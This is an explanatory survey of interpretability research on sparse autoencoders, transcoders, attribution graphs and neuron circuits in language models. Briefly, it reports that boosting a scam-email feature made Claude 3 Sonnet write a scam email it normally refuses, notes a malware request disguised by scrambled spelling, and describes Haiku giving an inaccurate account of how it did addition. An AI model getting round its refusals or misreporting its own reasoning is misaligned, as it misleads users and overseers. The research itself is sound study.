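Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In such a small model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost proportional to its activation, so the effect is easy to check. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features, eight per neuron. They left 460 of these features out of their overall analysis, 168 because they never fired in 100 million examples and 292 because they fired extremely rarely.

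"Towards Monosemanticity" examines in detail a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5.

The feature also misses some Arabic text. It does not fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but another Arabic feature fires exactly there. The correlation between the feature's activation and a simple measure of whether the text is Arabic was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

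To see what the feature does, the researchers set it to zero while the model processed Arabic text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts sometimes got better. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature. The autoencoder had learned only from activations, so these effects on the output are independent evidence that the interpretation is right.

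A catalogue of the 512 neurons would not have revealed this Arabic feature. When the team searched the top twenty examples for every neuron, they found only one in Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team chose the Arabic feature as an easy case because a program can recognise Arabic characters. Other features were a surprise, including three in one dictionary for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Like the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, this feature picks out a distinction that researchers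 were unlikely to look for.

### Features and neurons on the same tests

To find out whether typical features are as clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from eleven ranges between zero and the highest activation, because the top examples alone can make a mixed neuron look simple. He based each score on how specific his explanation was and whether it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. The team considered a feature or neuron quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

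The difference is very large, but it comes from one judge's ratings of 162 features and neurons. The team therefore repeated the comparison with automatic labels, using the method of Bills and colleagues with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. The scoring was stricter because half the test examples came from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. Features again scored much higher than neurons.

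In a second automatic test, Claude used the label to judge whether a feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is more informative than the first because the labels were based only on the texts that activate each feature. The result also shows that labels based on inputs are far from perfect predictors of effects on the output.

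Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, released a few weeks before the Anthropic study. In automatic tests, their features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. The features also helped locate the causes of a behaviour more precisely. Huben and colleagues hoped the method would bring researchers closer to "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

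*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that the features of sparse autoencoders were much more interpretable than neurons, even when the neurons were made sparse by keeping only the largest activations. This comparison matters because something that fires rarely is easier to describe than something that is always active, so sparsity alone could have explained the features' advantage.

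Being easier to describe doesn't make features better parts for a circuit, though, as the results of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark showed.

### From 4,096 features to 34 million

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

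Many features were more abstract than those of the small model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another responds to errors in computer code, such as division by zero. It fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

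The researchers then steered the model by fixing features at unusual values.

| Feature | Value, relative to its maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times | The model invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times | The model ignores a bug and gives the output the code would have had without it |
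| Addition | 5 times | The model says that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 times | The model writes a scam email it would normally refuse to write |

These results fit the labels, which the researchers had chosen only from the inputs that activate the features. But ordinary text never produces an activation ten times the maximum. As in the dispute over patching single directions, the experiments show that the features can control the model, but they show less about how the model normally uses them.

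Removing features that are active at their ordinary values gives better evidence on that question. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" changed. The two most influential features were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking the features by activation gave a less useful list. The feature for wanting to be alone still came first, but one of the next two responded to the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and the other to the word "alone".

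Most of Sonnet's features also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The team also had Claude 3 Opus write labels and predict activations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher.

### A new atlas

This work aimed to find better components for circuits, but it first produced another atlas. Bricken and colleagues published a page for every feature in their dictionaries, with example texts, the tokens the feature makes more or less likely, and the effect of removing it. Features have identifiers, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge, just as the car detector in OpenAI's *Microscope* was 4c:447. The entries contain more information than those in the neuron atlases because they usually include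 effects on the output.

Public catalogues soon followed. Claude's weights are secret, and few researchers outside companies could afford to train dictionaries for a whole model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore released *Gemma Scope*, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B version. The autoencoders cover the outputs of the blocks within each layer as well as the residual stream. Anyone can browse the features on Neuronpedia, a website for sparse autoencoder research that opened to researchers in 2024. Google's later Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

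Everyone who catalogues a model's neurons starts from the same fixed list, but the features in a learned dictionary depend on how many its makers decide to train, as well as on λ, the training texts and the random starting weights. This difference causes most of the problems with learned features.

Templeton and colleagues point out an irony in treating a language model's neurons as data to be explained with this kind of dictionary. Neuroscientists first used such dictionaries to model biological neurons, which they took to be the sparse building blocks of natural images.

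### What the dictionaries leave out

A neuron atlas covers all of a layer's activations, even if its labels are poor, while a dictionary only approximates them. Bricken and colleagues replaced the small model's MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The increase in loss was 21% of the increase from setting the whole MLP to zero, so they said that the features recovered 79% of the loss. For example, if the model's loss were normally 3.0 and rose to 4.0 without the MLP, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

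For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If a vector lies 10 units from the average and the features account for 65% of the squared distance, the squared error is 35. The missing part then has a length of √35, or about 5.9, which is more than half the original distance. Templeton and colleagues cite experiments by Wes Gurnee, who found that removing this unexplained part had effects of its own and described the errors as pathological. A circuit drawn only with features omits whatever the model computes with the unexplained part.

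Some of the concepts missing from the dictionaries are rare ones. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept usually had its own feature only if its frequency in the training texts was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features.

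Larger dictionaries also waste more of their capacity. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest Sonnet dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features in use.

The defence is that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models build representations from reusable parts. However, Templeton and colleagues don't claim that their dictionary of features is nearly complete. They think it may be too small by orders of magnitude, and that finding all the features with current methods would take more computing than training the model did. Huben and colleagues had stressed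 that training a dictionary takes far less computing than training the model. These claims can both be true, since a complete dictionary would take much more computing than a partial one, but only a complete one would provide the guarantee Huben and colleagues hoped for.

### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, their features split. The small model's 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, its 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and its 16,384-feature dictionary had more. One San Francisco feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In one of the small model's larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

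Bricken and colleagues regard feature splitting as useful. A small dictionary summarizes what a larger one shows in detail, so finding the correct number of features matters less than one might think. The finer features can also differ in the words they predict. A feature for "the" in general mathematical prose predicts words such as "denominator", while one for "the" in machine learning texts predicts "dataset" and "classifier". But larger dictionaries don't simply subdivide the features in smaller ones, since features merge as well as split. Researchers using dictionaries of different sizes will draw the same circuit with different nodes, and neither dictionary shows which nodes the model uses.

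Absorption does more damage to labels. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular unit directions s and t. The activations for "short" are s + t. The autoencoder can represent them by setting both features to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it changes the second direction to (s + t)/√2, it can reconstruct "short" perfectly with that feature alone, at an activation of √2, leaving the first at 0. The penalty then falls to about 1.41λ.

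The loss therefore rewards a dictionary whose "begins with S" feature fires on "sand" and "seven" but not on "short". The label looks right in every example that activates the feature, so people will find the exception only if they test words on which it should fire. The Arabic feature also fails to fire on "al-", where a narrower feature fires instead, and this looks like the same problem.

Templeton and colleagues measured whether a concept was present when its feature fired, but found it much harder to measure how reliably the feature fired when the concept was present. Absorption affects this reliability. Huang and colleagues had found that neurons, too, can fail to fire on examples that fit their labels, as when the neuron for days of the week did not fire on "Thursday". In a learned feature, the training loss can directly cause such failures.

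### Other seeds and random networks

If features are the real parts of a model, retraining it with a different random seed should produce the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their seed, made a dictionary for each, and matched every feature in the first with the most similar one in the second. The Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91, but the median over all features was only 0.72, which means that one feature accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

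The median for neurons was 0.46, so features carry over between models better than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that features exist beyond a single model. The remaining difference could come from the transformers, the dictionaries, or both, and the comparison doesn't separate these sources. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds and duplicated features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. However, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that dictionaries trained separately on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learned features with very similar meanings, judging by their labels.

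Random networks provide another test because they have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the dictionary's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The team could not interpret the others, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or other recognisable kinds of text. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the shuffled one.

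*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores don't detect this difference. One reason is that the scores measure how easy a feature is to describe, not whether the network learned it. A feature that fires only on "file" is simple to label, and the label predicts its activations perfectly, but a network can have such a feature without training, as long as it receives different numbers for different tokens.

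This weakens the automatic comparisons between features and neurons, at least as evidence that the model computes with features. The best reply is evidence of how features affect the model's outputs, such as the Arabic feature's effect on Arabic tokens. That evidence is strong for the features researchers have examined closely, but they have to collect it separately for each feature.

### Repairs

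Some faults come from the training method and have partial remedies. Shrinkage arises because the penalty grows with a feature's activation. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold θ to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The penalty can then count the active features instead of adding up their activations. In the French contract example, an activation of 9.5 would no longer give a lower penalty than an activation of 10.

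Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, are meant to reduce splitting and absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations by itself. The features in the smallest dictionary have to remain general because it has no narrower features to cover the exceptions. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training penalties again, this time to make the dictionaries more robust.

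Hu and colleagues make the most ambitious claim. Their dictionaries reproduced the activations almost perfectly. They also used thresholds, and they proved that such autoencoders can recover the right set of directions if the activations really are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular ones. The dictionary had to grow with the amount of data, because more data contained more units to find. This is consistent with rare concepts appearing in Sonnet's larger dictionaries. It also limits the claim, because a dictionary that is complete for one collection of activations can still lack concepts that never occurred in that collection.

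It is also hard to tell when a repair has worked. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate standards, and improving on one can worsen another. Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their metrics but made the features harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

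Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would describe the model's state at that point, not how the model got there. Templeton and colleagues also suspected that models spread many features over several layers, so a single-layer dictionary can't fully capture them. Anthropic's later work on circuits therefore used transcoders that span several layers and imitate what the MLP blocks compute.

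## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines features on a single prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how features in one layer produce features in later layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presented a method for drawing attribution graphs of the features active on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

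### From autoencoders to transcoders

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues had already built circuits whose nodes were features learned by sparse autoencoders. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

MLP blocks make such circuits hard to interpret. An autoencoder describes the activations entering or leaving a block, but a feature on one side still connects to a feature on the other through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of that connection varies with the input.

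Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP block, h, and learns to produce the same output:

f = σ(W_in h + b_in)

MLP(h) ≈ W_out f + b_out

As Barez and colleagues explain, a transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the MLP block's output. Its two formulas together have the same form as an MLP block. It is in effect a much wider block with only a few hidden units active at once, so its features can take the place of the original block's neurons. Ignoring attention and rescaling, two transcoder features in different layers are connected only through the residual stream. Because the residual stream is additive, a single fixed weight describes their direct connection.

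### A sparse copy of the MLP blocks

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLP blocks of a model together. A feature in layer k reads the residual stream at that layer, but it can write to the MLP output of layer k and of every later layer. If xᵏ is the stream at layer k and aᵏ is the list of feature activations there, the reconstructed MLP output of layer l is

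aᵏ = JumpReLU(W_encᵏ xᵏ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_decᵏ⃗ˡ aᵏ

where W_decᵏ⃗ˡ contains what the features of layer k write to layer l. Training minimises the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average. The team also trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small research model with 18 layers, which they used for most of their measurements.

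Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits because their features can write to many layers. Language models often repeat the same information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders learn a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. For another analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

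The shorter path can also be wrong. In the version with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, so it misdescribes the original model if the same interaction occurs there.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP block's output with the transcoder's and call the result a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which removed many of the easiest cases. Barez and colleagues point out that the prompts were short and the model small, and advise checking the match on the model and task being studied. The 50% match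 rate can't be assumed for Haiku, where the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore run the original model and record

- how much each attention head attends to each earlier position,
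- the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream, and
- the difference between each MLP block's real output and its reconstruction.

They then build a local replacement model, which uses the recorded attention patterns and rescaling numbers as constants and adds the recorded differences as error terms. If a block's real output is (4, 3) and the reconstruction is (3.5, 3.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

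On this prompt, the local model's output exactly matches the original's. The error terms guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

Freezing the attention patterns and the rescaling leaves only one nonlinear step, the threshold of each feature. Below that step, everything is addition. The effect of feature s on feature t is

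A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) sums over all routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

Suppose a Texas feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Dallas feature, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from a feature for the word "state", and 0.4 from an error term. If the total of 3 is above the threshold, the feature's activation is 3. The graph attributes two thirds of this to the Dallas feature. The 0.4 can't be traced further back, because error terms have no incoming edges.

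### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least important parts. It converts the edges into each node's shares of the next node's total input, ignoring signs, and adds up the influence along all paths. If A now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose a Texas feature directly supplies 20% of the input to the token "Austin". It also supplies 50% of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that feature supplies 60% of the token's input. The Texas feature's total influence on the token is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

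Cutting nodes from the graph leaves out some of the input to the important nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of that input, and the default graph with 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

Researchers do the next step by hand, reading example texts for each remaining feature, labelling it, and grouping features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, when a smaller model than Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group the three together. They tried several ways of automating the grouping, but none covered all the cases they needed. A finished diagram may therefore have about ten boxes, chosen partly by judgement.

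### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model, so the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original. They change the activations of a group of features, write the resulting changes into the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the later layers on the result.

If the graph in this test has a path from A to B to C and then to a token, lowering A will lower B almost automatically, because the connection between them is a fixed weight and the experiment holds attention constant. Only the changes in C and in the output are informative, so Lindsey and colleagues put most trust in the output. They chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

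Other choices favour a positive result. In *Circuit Tracing*, the team usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so the team set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They argue that the features capture only part of the mechanism, and that the rest keeps working unless they overcompensate. That is plausible, but in many of the experiments these negative values put the model into states that ordinary text would not produce.

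### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that answer from similar sentences, or worked out the state first and then the capital. A catalogue of features would list Dallas, Texas and Austin in either case.

In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features both activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly. The graph therefore contains a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It also contains a shortcut, a direct positive connection from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

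Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activations in Haiku itself.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas and Austin features weaken, features for capitals in general barely change, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the features for the word "capital" | Features for capitals in general and for Austin weaken, and Texas features barely change |
| Inhibit the features for capitals in general | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
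| Inhibit the Texas features and activate California features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is the best evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers took the California features from a different prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. The original prompt still mentioned Dallas, and nothing in it referred to California. If the California features just promoted anything Californian, the model might be expected to answer "Los Angeles" at least as readily as "Sacramento". The answer "Sacramento" suggests that the rest of the circuit looks up the capital of whichever state's features are active. Similar swaps worked with other places, although those that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger activation.

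Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe this as two-step symbolic reasoning. The interventions support the two steps but don't justify calling them symbolic, since the shortcut from Dallas to Austin works alongside the two-step path and the experiments don't establish how much of the answer depends on each.

The diagram also simplifies the features. One feature in the Texas group fires on texts about law and government in Texas, which matters little here but could matter on another prompt. One late feature, active just before the model outputs "Austin", lowers the score of that answer. It resembles the negative name movers in GPT-2, and Lindsey and colleagues likewise suspect that it regulates the model's confidence, though they are unsure.

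### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In another experiment, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated these rhyme features, which then affected the final word. The rabbit features also contributed to the earlier word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When they suppressed the rabbit features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit".

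The team suppressed the features for both rhymes and activated a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the final word only at the line break. If the feature merely promoted the word "green" wherever it was active, the intervention should have worked later in the line as well.

The researchers also activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word in 70% of cases. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either they counted a little loosely or the feature represents the animal more than the word. Many of the new endings also failed to rhyme. These tests therefore show that such features can determine how a line ends, but not how the model normally chooses a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original couplet is closer to the normal case, because the model had activated that feature on its own.

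The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan every line, or the transcoder may lack features for many of the words it plans.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes from a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the team's summary of the two papers, understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

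Some failures come from the transcoder. When a request for malicious software was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused the request, but the analysis could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Scrambled text is rare in the training data, so the transcoder reconstructs it badly. This limits the method's usefulness for studying attacks on a model.

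The graphs also show only active features, but the model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are inactive. The team found them by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin. This comparison works if researchers already suspect what is missing, but they can't use it to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

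For ordinary prompts, the graphs predict the effects of interventions moderately well. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. In a broader comparison, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). Further from the change, the two models diverged, and their effects differed greatly in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so imitating each layer's output more closely does not guarantee imitating the mechanism more closely.

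### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are held constant, a graph shows which information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. This hardly matters for the Dallas prompt, but for some other prompts it leaves out the part of the computation that needed explaining.

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at a second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current one. The attribution graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" features lead to the output "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as a step backwards, since earlier work on induction heads had already explained why the head attends to "Sally". A graph with frozen attention would also leave out how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 redirect the attention of the name mover heads.

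The graph can leave out much of how the model reaches an answer. When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but doesn't show how the model knew the date. The researchers then found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. But the researchers could only guess how the features direct the attention heads.

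Attention can be broken down into features too. The raw score that determines how strongly position i attends to position j is

score = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features. In the example of Aunt Sally, one would expect a large term for the pair "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The drawback is the number of pairs. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 for a single head and a single pair of positions. Several heads may also share the work, in which case no head's list would be complete. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended attribution graphs with terms of this kind.

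### Why one graph is not a general mechanism

The edges of an attribution graph depend on the activations, attention patterns and error terms of one prompt, so rewording a question can produce a different graph. The curve circuits in InceptionV1, by contrast, consist of weights, which are the same for every image.

Haiku's features are often too narrow to carry over from one prompt to another. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. This is feature splitting, which also occurs in sparse autoencoders, and it gets worse as the transcoder gets larger.

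The team also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in groups that seemed common to all three languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The computation seems to be partly shared, and comparing only the graphs would have understated how much.

A more general circuit would use the fixed weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these weights, but most of the connections were hard to interpret, probably because many are interference weights. In the 18-layer model, even many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one feature matters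 because it keeps another inactive.

The method came closest to a general mechanism in addition, where the researchers could test every case. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the result, roughly 92, while another works out the last digit. A feature on the second path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The two paths together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. (When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts.)

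The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems, in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 must date from 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is much better evidence of a reusable mechanism than a single graph, but it required searching other texts and running another intervention.

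The researchers also used addition to check their feature labels. They had made numerous mistakes when working from example texts alone. For instance, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, and corrected this only when they saw its activations on all the sums. There is no such complete list of cases for features about refusals or unfamiliar names.

### Tools, replications and later work

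In 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It computes and displays graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set features to new values and observe the output. People without access to Claude could check the method on open models, and view and share graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions there.

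Barez and colleagues nevertheless found few further uses of cross-layer transcoders by 2026. Apart from the open-source work, they list a study of how a model decides that one number is greater than another, and a study of multilingual representations. They attribute the scarcity to the difficulty of training the transcoders and using the graphs. The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in every layer write to all later layers.

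Other work has looked beyond single answers to what a model can report about itself. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for its answer contained the two parallel paths instead. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. The paper relates them to global workspace theory from cognitive science, in which a small part of what the mind processes becomes available to many other processes and to speech.

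The tracing procedure doesn't require a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues also made graphs with separate transcoders for each layer and with the model's own neurons, including only neurons whose activation was above a threshold. The neurons did worst on all the team's measures, but the team still expected attribution graphs made from them to produce plenty of interesting findings.

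## Circuits built from neurons again

When Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs from neurons, the graphs were worse than those built from transcoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that circuit researchers had not yet tested neurons properly. The Anthropic team had selected neurons by how strongly they fired rather than by how much they affected the answer, and other studies had measured neurons at the wrong point in the MLP block. With two changes to the usual method, Arora, Wu and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, built neuron circuits about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

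### Reading neurons before the output projection

An MLP block ends with the output projection, which multiplies the neurons' activations by the matrix W₂. Earlier comparisons with autoencoder features treated the outputs of this projection as the neurons. Those outputs have the same arbitrary axes as the residual stream, whereas the activations before the projection have a privileged basis.

Suppose only one neuron fires, with an activation of 2, and its column in W₂ is (0.5, −1, 0.5, 1). The block then adds (1, −2, 1, 2) to the stream. Describing this in a circuit takes one number before the projection and four after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the block's output has thousands of numbers.

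### Scoring every neuron with RelP

Patching neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients. Let v be a neuron's activation on a prompt, v′ its activation on an altered prompt, and m a measure of the answer, such as the logit difference. The simplest estimate of the neuron's effect is

(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

This is accurate only if m changes linearly between v′ and v. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two. Arora and colleagues used ten points in their comparison, which required ten backward passes through the model. Even with this averaging, the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

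RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass because it simplifies the model before calculating the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under that name, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time. The version for Llama has four rules.

| Part of the model | What it normally does | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the stream | Divides by a number that depends on the stream | Treats that number as a constant |
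| SiLU, Llama's activation function | Multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x | Treats the factor as a constant |
| Attention | Adds up values in proportions that depend on the text | Treats the proportions as constants |
| Gate in the MLP block | Multiplies two numbers that both depend on the stream | Halves the gradient |

The last rule halves the gradient to prevent double counting. A gated neuron's activation is s × g × u, where s is the constant factor from SiLU and g and u are the two numbers that the gate multiplies. If s = 1, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to g is 3, so g's credit is 2 × 3 = 6. Likewise, u's credit is 3 × 2 = 6, and the total of 12 is twice the activation. Halving the gradient reduces each credit to 3, so the total equals the activation. Without this rule, a path through five gated blocks would get 2⁵ = 32 times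 the correct credit.

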